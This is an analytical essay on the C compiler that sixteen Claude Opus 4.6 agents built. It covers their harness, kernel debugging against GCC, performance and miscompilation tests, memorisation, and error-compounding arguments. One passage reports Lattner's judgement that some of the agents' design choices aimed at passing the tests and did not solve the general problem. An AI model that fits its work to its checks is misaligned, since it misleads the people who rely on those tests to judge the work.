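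The agents had no other way to communicate, and no agent managed the rest. Each usually picked the next most obvious problem, but Carlini gave some of them special roles. One merged duplicate code, because models often reimplement existing functions. Others worked on the compiler's speed, the efficiency of its output, the documentation, or the overall design, which they judged as an experienced Rust programmer would.

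Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and feedback. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a user who pointed out that an engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and finding ways around problems that stopped the agents. The models therefore did not work alone, though this does not establish how much of the result depended on the engineer's work. Carlini does not describe writing any of the compiler himself.

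### When all sixteen agents hit the same bug

At first the work was easy to divide, because there were hundreds of failing tests and each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite or the programming language Lua.

The agents couldn't divide up the Linux kernel in this way because its thousands of files form one program. If that program doesn't start, the failure alone doesn't show which file is wrong. All the agents ran into the same bug, each fixed it, and they overwrote one another's changes, so having sixteen agents was no better than having one.

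Carlini solved this by using GCC, a trusted existing compiler, as a reference to check CCC. His new test program had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and CCC compile the rest. If the kernel worked, CCC had compiled its share correctly. If it didn't, the agent could give some of CCC's files back to GCC and try again. For example, if CCC had compiled 256 files and one was bad, an agent could find it in eight builds by giving back half of the remaining suspects each time. Because the files were chosen at random, different agents found different bugs.

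Some pairs of files failed when CCC compiled both but worked when GCC compiled either one. To find these pairs, Carlini used delta debugging, which removes parts of a failing case until only those needed for the failure remain. Eventually CCC could compile all the files except some start-up code on PCs.

### Cost and size

The nearly 2,000 sessions took two weeks and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 each. Carlini calls this extremely expensive compared with a subscription to Claude, but a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself.

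The agents produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a review by a developer who has written industrial compilers, counts 106,000 lines in 351 files. The agents output 140 million tokens, or more than 1,300 for each of those lines. A line of Rust is perhaps ten tokens long, so only about 1% of their output ended up in the compiler. The rest must have been reasoning, commands, notes, tests and code that they later replaced.

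### Earlier models on the same task

Carlini had used the compiler as a test for every model in the Claude 4 series. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was the first to write one that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real project. Less than three months later, Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler that could compile large real projects.

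This is good evidence of rapid progress, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Carlini gives no scores for the earlier attempts and doesn't say whether those models had the same tests, budget or GCC method for the kernel. Some of the improvement may have come from a better harness, but that is unlikely to explain all of it if the early models had trouble producing a basic compiler.

### What Anthropic claimed, and the limits it admitted

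According to Carlini, CCC can build a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86 (the processor family most PCs use), ARM and RISC-V. It also compiles the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, the video software FFmpeg, the emulator QEMU and the game Doom. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests, which use awkward C programs to expose bugs.

CCC's best-known limit is that on x86 it calls GCC to compile the code that runs when Linux starts to boot. An x86 processor starts in a 16-bit mode inherited from chips of the 1970s, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in it. CCC could produce correct code for this mode, but it came to more than 60 kilobytes, and the agents never managed to write a proper 16-bit code generator. ARM and RISC-V don't have this problem.

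The agents started on the assembler and linker last, and both still had bugs, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration video. He also warned that CCC couldn't compile every project, and that the code it produced ran slower than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisation turned off. He judged CCC's Rust code reasonable, but well below what an expert would write. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*.

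Progress slowed, and this is the most important limit for the argument about transformers. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these faults but only partly succeeded, because the fixes often broke other features. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do. This fits the critics' prediction that workarounds fail as tasks get longer. But the agents reached this limit only after building a compiler that could compile a kernel, and the record of earlier models suggests that each new model raises the limit.

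### The "hello world" issue

Within hours of the release, a user reported on GitHub that CCC couldn't compile the example in its own instructions, a program that prints a greeting. The report drew more than 200 comments, many of them jokes, according to harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026).

The cause was minor. On new installations of Fedora and Ubuntu, two versions of Linux, CCC looked in the wrong folders for two header files, stddef.h and stdarg.h. The program includes a standard header file that needs both. They normally come with the compiler because they describe things that differ between compilers, such as how a function that takes a variable number of arguments finds them.

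CCC compiled the same kind of program on other machines without this error. In *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC*, for example, it compiled about a dozen tests on a Google Cloud machine, nearly all of which used the same standard header. The error is therefore weak evidence of how well CCC translates C, but it shows that CCC relied on details of the machine it ran on. Even LCCC's *Getting Started*, the guide to a modified version of CCC from April 2026, tells users to install GCC for these headers.

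### Why the kernel failed to link

harshanu.space tested CCC on the x86 kernel, using the same version of Linux that Anthropic said would boot. CCC compiled all 2,844 C files without an error, but the build then failed at the linker with about 40,784 unresolved-reference errors.

The two results are compatible because the builds used different tools. Anthropic's demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker. For the independent test, harshanu.space turned on only the option that sends 16-bit code to GCC, and also used GCC for the files already in assembly language. CCC's own assembler therefore had to produce the object files for the 2,844 C files.

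The errors suggest that assembler was at fault. They came from faulty entries for two kernel tables. One lists places in the code where the kernel can switch features such as tracing on and off while it runs. The other lists the functions that add-on modules may use. The entries are relocations and symbols, which an assembler writes into the object file. GCC's assembler would probably have written them correctly. A rebuild with GCC's assembler and nothing else changed would test this.

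This makes Anthropic's claim narrower than it sounded to many readers. CCC translated the kernel's C code, but the x86 demonstration depended on GCC for the start-up code, assembly and linking. The independent build can't confirm even the narrower claim. In unchar1's Hacker News thread *Claude’s C Compiler vs. GCC*, josephcsible objected that a compiler can accept every file and still produce wrong code. Only starting the kernel would show that the code is right, and this build never got that far. Another commenter noted that the project's published results showed a boot test only for RISC-V, so the evidence that the x86 version boots is mainly Carlini's own report.

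### Register spilling

The code CCC generates is slow partly because it moves values in and out of memory far more than necessary. A PC processor has 16 general-purpose registers, and it can use a value in a register much faster than one in memory. When a function needs more values at once than there are registers, the compiler has to spill some of them, which means keeping them in memory and loading them again later. A good compiler spills as little as it can and picks values the program rarely uses.

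CCC spills values to memory even when registers are free. In the example `int c = a + b;`, a and b arrive in two registers. *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* shows that CCC immediately copies both to memory, then loads them back to add them. GCC without optimisation also stores them, but with shorter instructions. At its highest setting, -O3, GCC uses the single instruction given earlier and doesn't access memory.

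GCC's optimisation settings run from -O0, which means almost no optimisation, to -O3. CCC accepts the same settings but ignores them. harshanu.space found that CCC's output for SQLite was byte-for-byte identical at -O0 and -O2, because the same 15 optimisation passes run every time.

Spilling slows some programs more than others. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran used CCC to compile a simulator of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, and ran it for 47 million steps. Tests by harshanu.space included a small program with 32 variables and a set of 42 SQLite operations. LCCC's *Benchmarks* gives times for the original CCC on several short programs.

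| Program | GCC -O0 | GCC -O2 | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine (Gnanasekaran) | 0.42 s | 0.14 s | 0.38 s |
| 32 variables with a switch statement (harshanu.space) | 2.0 s | 0.21 s | 8.6 s |
| Loop with 32 variables (LCCC) | – | 0.08 s | 0.15 s |
| Matrix multiplication (LCCC) | – | 0.004 s | 0.029 s |
| SQLite, 42 operations (harshanu.space) | 10.3 s | 6.1 s | 2 h 6 min |

Carlini's warning doesn't hold for every program. In the first row, CCC's version of the simulator ran slightly faster than GCC's unoptimised one. It executed 3.3 times as many instructions as GCC's -O2 version but took only 2.8 times as long. The extra instructions were mostly simple loads and stores, and the processor could run several of them at once.

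Apart from SQLite, programs compiled with CCC took about 2 to 42 times as long to run as the same programs compiled with GCC at -O2. Spilling explains only part of this slowdown. LCCC's *Roadmap* reports that better register assignment made programs with many variables 20 to 25% faster. GCC also replaces slow operations with faster ones and produces code that works on several numbers at once, which CCC mostly doesn't do.

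### The query that ran 158,000 times slower

The most widely repeated measurement is that SQLite ran 737 times slower when compiled with CCC than when compiled with GCC without optimisation. Nearly all of the slowdown came from one of the 42 operations, a query that took 0.047 seconds with GCC and 7,432 seconds with CCC, about 158,000 times as long. Without that query, SQLite was about 15 times slower with CCC, and without the next slowest query as well, it was about 10 times slower.

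The slow query finds the rows of one table whose value doesn't appear in a second table. According to harshanu.space, SQLite compares each of about 100,000 rows with each of about 10,000, for a billion comparisons in total. Spilling makes each comparison about four times slower, and the larger program fits less well into the processor's fast memory, which slows it by another factor of two or three. According to the article, these penalties add up to a factor of 158,000 over the billion comparisons.

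This explanation can't be right. As the commenter teraflop pointed out in unchar1's thread, if every comparison takes 12 times as long, a billion comparisons also take 12 times as long. GCC's version also ran too quickly to have made a billion comparisons. It finished in 0.047 seconds, which would allow 0.047 billionths of a second for each one. A single clock cycle on a 4-gigahertz processor takes 0.25 billionths of a second, and SQLite needs many cycles to compare two values, so the two versions must have done different amounts of work.

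GCC's time does fit how SQLite normally handles such a query. SQLite runs the inner query once, stores the 10,000 values in sorted order and looks up each row of the first table among them. Each lookup takes about 14 comparisons. At 100,000 lookups in 0.047 seconds, each would take about half a millionth of a second, which is plausible.

CCC's version spent 74 milliseconds on each row, about 150,000 times as long. That is far too long for one lookup, even with heavy spilling, but enough time to scan all 10,000 values or rebuild the sorted list for each row.

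teraflop suspected a miscompilation, which means that the compiler silently produced a program that behaves differently from its source code. Suppose, for example, that SQLite keeps a flag to show that the list is ready, and CCC's version reads the flag wrongly. It would then repeat the work for every row and still return the right answer. That would agree with harshanu.space's report that both versions gave the same results. But the flag is only an example, and the real cause may be more complicated. A query that asked for the values that do appear in the second table slowed down by a factor of 777, so the fault affected similar queries very unequally.

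A change of method alone can have a large effect. In the SQLite User Forum thread *Query performance regression after v3.33.0 (OP_SeekScan?)*, a user reported that a related kind of query became about 500 times slower after an SQLite upgrade, and suspected that a new search method was the cause.

CCC's optimiser may also break SQLite. SQLite ran properly with every optimisation turned on only after LCCC's developer fixed more than 36 bugs that produced wrong results. But some of those bugs may have come from the developer's own additions.

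Nobody seems to have published a diagnosis of the slowdown. SQLite can count the internal steps each query takes, so it would not be hard to narrow down the cause. If the CCC build took far more steps than the GCC build, the cause would be extra work rather than slow instructions. Until someone checks, the factor of 737 is a poor measure of how efficient CCC's code is.

### Tests with random programs

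Miscompilations are a more serious fault than slow code, because the user gets no warning. Compiler researchers look for them with programs that generate random C code. Two of the best known, Csmith and YARPGen, come from John Regehr's research group. YARPGen can predict what each program it generates should print. With Csmith, testers compile each program with two compilers and compare the results.

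A user on GitHub reported that CCC miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr (2026) then ran YARPGen in a loop and reduced each failure to a few lines. He gave these short programs to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and asked it to fix the bugs in CCC. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 tests each with Csmith and YARPGen found no more bugs.

Several of the bugs came from confusing signed and unsigned numbers. In one program that CCC got wrong, an unsigned variable holds 3,357,492,005. If a compiler reads the same 32 bits as a signed number, it gets −937,475,291, and a later division gives a different answer. Regehr says these are the mistakes of someone who hasn't read the C standard carefully. In GCC, by contrast, random testing mostly finds faults in complicated optimisations.

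So the 99% pass rate on test suites overstated how well CCC would handle new programs. The comparison isn't exact, because random programs combine features in ways that ordinary test programs don't. But the agents had used test suites to guide their work, and the random programs were new.

The small number of fixes supports a more favourable conclusion. Eleven changes were enough for the part of C that the two tools cover, and Codex made them guided only by the short programs and comparisons with existing compilers. Regehr notes that the compiler could have been so specialised for its original tests that no modest repair would make it work more generally. He did not check whether the fixes were well written, and he expects that CCC has more bugs in the parts of C that his tools don't generate.

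### Errors that CCC doesn't report

A compiler should also reject programs that break the rules of C, and CCC often doesn't. *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* tested both compilers on six faulty programs. GCC reported a problem in all six, while CCC reported only a missing semicolon and an undeclared variable. It accepted a function call with too many arguments, two conflicting definitions of the same variable, a function with no return type, and text assigned to a whole-number variable.

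Shape of Code found the same weakness. CCC handled several rare C features, including complex numbers and unusual rules about where a name is valid, but it failed to reject arithmetic on structs. The review suggests that this is because the model learned from code that compiles, which contains few such errors. The project's tests may also be responsible, because a test that compiles a valid program and checks its output can't show whether the compiler would accept an invalid one.

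The same may be true of an optimisation that Shape of Code found in the source. It should prevent a program from computing the same expression twice, but the machine code compiled from a few test programs still repeated the computation. A missing optimisation doesn't change what a program prints, so ordinary tests would not detect it.

### How hard is this for people?

Many reactions compared CCC with GCC, which thousands of people have improved since 1987. InfoQ quotes Steve Sinofsky, a former head of Windows at Microsoft, who objected that GCC did not take 37 years to write. It already worked for the C of 1987, and much of the later work was to keep up with new processors and changes to the language.

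CCC is better compared with what one programmer or a small team could write. Regehr places it above what students produce in a compiler course but far below GCC and Clang, and says it isn't even a useful prototype for people who work on those compilers. He also thinks many programmers couldn't write a compiler this capable in six months. To show how hard the work is, he cites George Necula, who expected to spend two weeks on CIL, a program that reads and analyses C, but was still fixing bugs a year later. Many of those bugs were caused by real programs, such as Linux, that don't follow the C standard.

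An expert could do better. In 2004, Fabrice Bellard's Tiny C Compiler, a much smaller program, could compile and boot a slightly modified Linux kernel. In unchar1's thread, one programmer said nobody had accepted his $40,000 offer to write a compiler that could build a bootable Linux. Anthropic's project cost about half as much.

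## Did the models recall existing compilers or work one out?

Carlini asked the agents for a compiler written "from scratch", but the source code of GCC, LLVM and many smaller C compilers has been public for years and was very probably in Opus 4.6's training data. Anthropic doesn't publish that data, so outsiders have to judge from the finished compiler how much the model took from existing ones. If it mostly repeated code it had read, CCC is weak evidence that a transformer can do unfamiliar work.

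### The clean-room label

Carlini called the project a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access while they worked. Programmers usually use the term more strictly. In the 1980s, companies that wanted to imitate the IBM PC's start-up software without copying it had one group of engineers study it and write a specification. A second group, who had never seen the original code, then wrote a new version from it. By that standard, someone who had read GCC's source could not write a clean-room C compiler, and neither could Opus 4.6. The press report *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* calls the label "somewhat misleading" because of the model's training data.

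Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, thought the setup was too strict in another way. He would have given the agents processor manuals and papers on compilers, which contain knowledge but not a rival's code. He tried this with an emulator for the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. One Claude Code session collected documentation from the web. He then deleted that session so that any source code it had found couldn't influence the next. A new session worked offline for 20 to 30 minutes and wrote an emulator of about 1,200 lines, which passed two well-known Z80 test programs.

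Sanfilippo then told fresh sessions of Claude Code and Codex that the emulator was probably stolen, and asked them to find the original. They found only similarities that the Z80 or common practice would explain. This is some evidence against copying, though the agents could have missed an obscure source. His procedure kept other people's code out of the context window, but the model could still have learned from such code in training, since Z80 emulators are common on the web.

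### Lattner's review

Lattner read CCC's source and its history, and called it a milestone but not a revolution. He was impressed that the agents had kept the parts of a large system consistent with one another. The first major commit (a saved set of changes) already contained the basic architecture, which was the standard one that universities teach.

CCC's intermediate representation looks a lot like LLVM's. It includes GetElementPtr, LLVM's name for the instruction that computes the address of an array element or a struct field. It also includes Mem2Reg. For a line such as `int c = a + b;`, a compiler can first store the sum in memory, then load it back when the function returns c. Mem2Reg removes the store and the load and uses the sum directly.

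Lattner concluded that GCC and LLVM were clearly in the training data and that Claude "effectively translated large swaths of them into Rust". He compared the result to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. That seems fair for the design, but few student compilers can compile the Linux kernel.

He thought several design choices aimed at passing tests instead of solving the general problem. Lattner gave three examples:

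- The code generator is a "toy" and poorly organised, and the optimiser reads assembly text back in instead of using an intermediate representation.
- The parser recovers badly from errors in a program and gets some unusual cases wrong.
- CCC doesn't appear to parse system headers, so it has the things its tests need written into it.

CCC does have an intermediate representation, so the first complaint must be about optimisations that run after code generation. SSA form makes explicit which comparison a jump depends on, but in assembly text one register holds different values at different times. In one of the 11 bugs Regehr found, for example, an optimisation merged a comparison with a later jump even when another instruction had reloaded the register in between, so the jump depended on the wrong value.

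Lattner considered the headers the most serious problem and, because of them, predicted that CCC would not generalise well beyond its test suite. He seems to have been at least partly wrong about the headers. The "hello world" error occurred because a standard header on the user's machine needed two others that CCC couldn't find, so CCC must have been reading that header.

Regehr's random programs are a better test of the prediction. The released version of CCC failed many of them, which supports Lattner. But 11 fixes were enough for the part of C that the programs cover, so CCC's design didn't prevent it from handling new programs.

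Lattner also wrote, "I see nothing novel in this implementation." The user skybrian, who posted the review on the forum Tildes, replied that the project wasn't trying to invent new compiler techniques. That is right, and Carlini had specified SSA form, which explains some of the similarity to LLVM. But the reply doesn't refute Lattner's wider argument. He thinks agents do well when a test can measure success, and nobody has a test suite for an idea that doesn't exist yet.

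### Copying, translating or deriving

The model could have produced a working compiler in three ways, and each would leave different traces.

| What the model did | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Copied: wrote out code it had memorised | Long passages that match an existing compiler, including its comments and bugs, with little trial and error |
| Translated: wrote new code for designs it knew | Familiar structure and names, but new text and new bugs |
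| Derived: worked out a design from the rules of C and the processor | Unfamiliar structure, and early designs that it later abandoned |

The early architecture and the LLVM names are strong evidence against the model having worked out how to build a compiler for itself. A model doing that would be unlikely to use the textbook layout in its first major commit, or to choose LLVM's name GetElementPtr.

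The main evidence for copying is Lattner's report that some observers found standard headers and utility code that closely resemble existing versions. The headers are weak evidence, because the C standard and the processor determine much of their content. For example, any correct header for an ordinary PC has to give 2,147,483,647 as the largest int. A long match in utility code would be harder to explain without copying. Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of CCC with other compilers.

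Copying can't easily explain the whole compiler. Regehr doesn't know of any C compiler written in Rust in the training data. A few small ones exist, such as the hobby project saltwater, but none is known to build Linux. The agents also produced 140 million tokens, while writing out 100,000 lines from memory would take only about a million.

CCC's bugs suggest the same thing. Regehr doesn't think his group ever found a bug like these in GCC, and remembers perhaps one or two in the early days of Clang. CCC also keeps values in memory when registers are free, which GCC and LLVM avoid when they optimise. If the agents had translated LLVM's method for assigning registers, the programs CCC compiles should have been much faster. So "large swaths" may be fair for the intermediate representation but seems too strong for the code generator.

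Sanfilippo makes a similar argument about the assembler. Turning instructions into bytes is mechanical and has many public examples, so a model reciting its training data should have done it easily. Yet the assembler was one of CCC's weakest parts. The agents started on it last, though, and may have had too little time.

The agents also fixed faults that no existing source could have described. For example, two kernel files failed only when CCC compiled both, because of a fault in code the agents had just written. Regehr's experiment with Codex is better documented. The compiler was less than a month old, so Codex couldn't have memorised the 11 fixes. It may well have recognised the general kind of mistake, as an experienced programmer would, but it still had to find each one in unfamiliar code.

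Translation therefore best explains most of CCC. Some small pieces may be copies, and the debugging involved a good deal of real problem-solving.

### How much code do models reproduce word for word?

Models sometimes reproduce code exactly, including its mistakes. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports that about 28% of the bugs GPT-4o produced were identical to known buggy code, though GPT-4o is an old model and short passages can match by chance. Leading models have also memorised solutions to test problems. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, after finding that leading models reproduced the reference solutions almost verbatim.

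Exact matching probably understates memorisation, as *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) points out, because a model may change a memorised passage slightly. *ReproBAIT* (2026), which tests whether agents can rebuild AI tools for biology, counts matches of at least 25 consecutive tokens and acknowledges that this misses memorised code the agent has reworded. The problem would be worse for CCC, which is written in Rust. Translating LLVM from C++ into Rust changes nearly every line, so a model could follow LLVM function by function and still show almost no overlap.

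*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, gives some indirect evidence about whole programs. It gave agents a specification and an empty folder, without internet access, and asked for a complete program. Each of the 186 tasks was based on a public GitHub project, so the models may have been trained on the originals, which had a median length of about 7,400 lines. The models generally wrote much less code than the originals, especially for the larger projects. This counts against wholesale copying, although the specifications left out some of what the originals do. Opus 4.6 solved only 22.6% of the tasks, so any training on the originals was usually not enough for it to produce a working version.

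### Programming languages with few examples

Another test for recall uses languages in which there is little code to remember. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five esoteric languages, which programmers invented as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck has eight commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks mean anything. GitHub lists 684,596 repositories under the topic Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare, whose programs read like plays.

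The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% of them in any of the esoteric languages, even with the documentation in the prompt. Three worked examples raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points. Lack of training data probably explains much of the gap, but the languages are also hard by design. Sorting a list in Brainfuck is laborious even for someone who knows the language well.

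Agents did far better on the same problems. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested models that could keep files, run their programs without limit and submit three times per problem. The first column gives GPT-5.4's best result from the earlier study, where it had at most five rounds of feedback.

| Language | GPT-5.4, earlier study | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Opus 4.6 as an agent |
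|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 87.5% |

Opus 4.6, the model that wrote CCC, often avoided writing Brainfuck by hand. On one problem it submitted a hand-written program of 1,884 bytes, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed. In Python it could name memory cells and reuse arithmetic routines. Such a generator does part of what a compiler does, translating named values and operations into primitive instructions. When the researchers banned generators, Opus 4.6 went from solving 64 Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29.

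They also tried to pass the method on to weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems unaided, 12 after reading a description of the strategy, and 64 with a library of working helper code. This suggests that knowing the textbook design would not have been enough to build CCC, since the agents also had to build parts that worked. But it also suggests that any compiler code the model remembered could have helped a lot.

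These results count against the idea that agents can program only in languages they have seen many examples of. They are weaker evidence of original design, because the problems were short, standard exercises that the models had certainly seen solved in other languages. Sharma and colleagues also don't claim that the esoteric languages were entirely new to the models. Using a language invented for the test would rule out prior exposure to the language.

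### Human compiler writers also learn from GCC

Lattner thinks it is ridiculous to criticise CCC for learning from earlier compilers, because he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang. Sanfilippo adds that programmers often download several existing implementations and read them carefully before writing their own.

This is a good reply if the question is whether agents can do useful engineering. Employers expect compiler engineers to know existing work such as SSA form and LLVM, not to reinvent it. Most software combines known techniques, so a system that can combine them reliably could do a great deal of paid work.

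The comparison with a human engineer is weaker when it comes to copying. A person who has studied GCC remembers how it works but can recite little of its code, whereas models can reproduce some of their training code almost word for word. This matters for copyright, and it also makes a finished program weaker evidence of what its author understood. The model has also probably read far more compilers than any engineer has. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, so by his definition the same compiler is less impressive coming from a model.

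Clang's developers also used what they had learned to do some things differently from GCC. They wanted clearer error messages and parts that other programming tools could reuse. CCC's handling of errors is one of its weakest points, and nothing in Lattner's review suggests that the agents that wrote it improved on the designs they knew. This doesn't show that they couldn't, because nobody had asked them to.

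People wrote the first compilers with hardly any earlier ones to learn from. IBM's team spent about 18 person-years on the first Fortran compiler, which it released in 1957. A comparable test for a transformer would be to train it on data without compilers or anything written about them, then ask it to build one. Nobody seems to have tried this with a large model.

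## Why did errors not ruin so long a project, and what did the tests and tools contribute?

Whether the agents remembered how to build a compiler or worked it out, they had to write 140 million tokens without their mistakes piling up. Yann LeCun has argued that language models can't do this. He reasons that a model builds on what it has already written, so each token is another chance to stray from a correct answer, and long answers almost always go wrong.

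### The compounding-error argument

Suppose each token has a probability ε of being an error that the model can't recover from, and the errors are independent. An answer of n tokens is correct only if it contains no such error:

P(correct) = (1 − ε)^n ≈ e^(−εn)

If ε is 1%, the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*). If it is 0.1%, the chance halves about every 700. LeCun's slide on the argument includes the words "assuming independence of errors" (quoted in PPC Land, *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*). In a 2024 interview, he called that "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He accepted that training can make errors rare on the questions people usually ask, but thought it could never cover the vast number of other possible questions.

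With one unrecoverable error per million tokens, the formula gives CCC about an e^−140 chance of success, or one in 10^61. A 50% chance would require fewer than one such error per 200 million tokens.

A defender of the argument could count only the million or so tokens that ended up in the compiler. At one error per million tokens, the chance of success would be 37%. But the finished compiler contained at least the 11 bugs that Regehr's random programs exposed. At 11 errors per million tokens, the formula puts the chance of success at one in 60,000, yet CCC compiled SQLite and many other programs.

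At least one assumption must therefore be false. Miranda lists three assumptions: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. Independence matters less than LeCun's caveat suggests. Even if errors depend on one another, the chance of a flawless text is the product of each token's chance of being right when every earlier token was right. That product still becomes tiny unless errors are extremely rare over most of the text.

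The assumption that errors cannot be corrected is the one that clearly fails for CCC. The agents often wrote faulty code, saw a test fail and changed the code. Models can also recover without tools. One reply in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, is that a model can write a wrong answer in its reasoning and then revise it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes the same point about long texts in general.

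LeCun could answer that ε covers only errors that are never repaired. The formula would then be correct, but we couldn't estimate ε from the mistakes we see models make, because the models may repair most of those mistakes. To estimate it, a critic would have to measure how often an agent makes a fatal mistake that neither it nor its tests ever find.

### What changes when errors can be repaired

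Miranda suggests a model in which a system is either on track or off track. At each step, a system that is on track goes wrong with probability ε, and one that is off track recovers with probability r. In the long run, the system is on track for a share r ÷ (r + ε) of the steps. If ε is 1% and r is 10%, that share is 91%, whether the task takes a thousand steps or a million. If r is zero, the model reduces to LeCun's formula. Miranda proposes testing whether this model or LeCun's better describes systems that work with a strict checker, but gives no measurements.

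For a software project, counting the remaining bugs is simpler. Suppose agents make 100,000 changes, 5% of them are wrong, and the tests catch 99% of the wrong ones. The tests then catch 4,950 of the 5,000 wrong changes and miss 50. If the agents' repairs are also wrong 5% of the time, about three more bugs get through. The number of bugs grows in proportion to the length of the project, but the project doesn't fail.

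The result depends heavily on the tests. With no tests, all 5,000 faults would remain. Halving the model's error rate would reduce the missed faults from 50 to 25, while tests that caught 99.9% of faults would reduce them to 5. These numbers are illustrative, and real tests don't catch an equal share of every kind of fault. CCC was tested mostly on valid programs, which may be why it still accepts many invalid ones.

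Even with good tests, errors can compound if repairs cause new faults. Suppose each repair causes b new faults on average. Removing one fault then takes 1 ÷ (1 − b) repairs in total, which is two if b is 0.5 and ten if b is 0.9. If b reaches 1, the agents make no progress however long they work. As a program grows, more of its parts depend on one another, so b is likely to rise. This would explain why CCC stalled near the end, when new features and repairs often broke old ones. A better model or better organised code could lower b.

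### Following a plan for thousands of steps

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses LeCun's assumptions to reach a more optimistic conclusion. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it has an even chance of completing ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p) steps without a mistake. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of 0.9 percentage points, which would look negligible on a test of single steps, therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same odds of success.

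They then tested how models behave in practice. Each model received a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to five-letter words. At every turn it saw one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns.

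The error rate also rose during the task. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters did almost perfectly when all the earlier answers were right, but wrong ones still made them less accurate. This is worse than LeCun assumed in his formula, because one mistake makes the next more likely.

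Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the history also helped the models that didn't reason, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully fix the problem. CCC's agents may have benefited in both ways, since Opus 4.6 can reason and every session began with an empty context. Confused reasoning could carry over to the next session only if an agent wrote it down, though faults in the code could still carry over.

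When Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words at once and allowed reasoning, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. GPT-5's result implies about one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps. That error rate is impressively low for a 2025 model, but much too high for a project as long as CCC without outside checks.

### METR's time horizons

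METR measures the length of a software, machine learning or cybersecurity task by how long skilled professionals take to complete it. It then has an agent try each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

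| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR corrected a mistake in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and has doubled roughly every three to four months since 2024.

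METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite has few tasks that long, so these estimates depend on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve. Shorter horizons are uncertain too. METR's first set of tasks gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, over an hour less than the larger set did.

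Multiplying the horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for the AIs as 30-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

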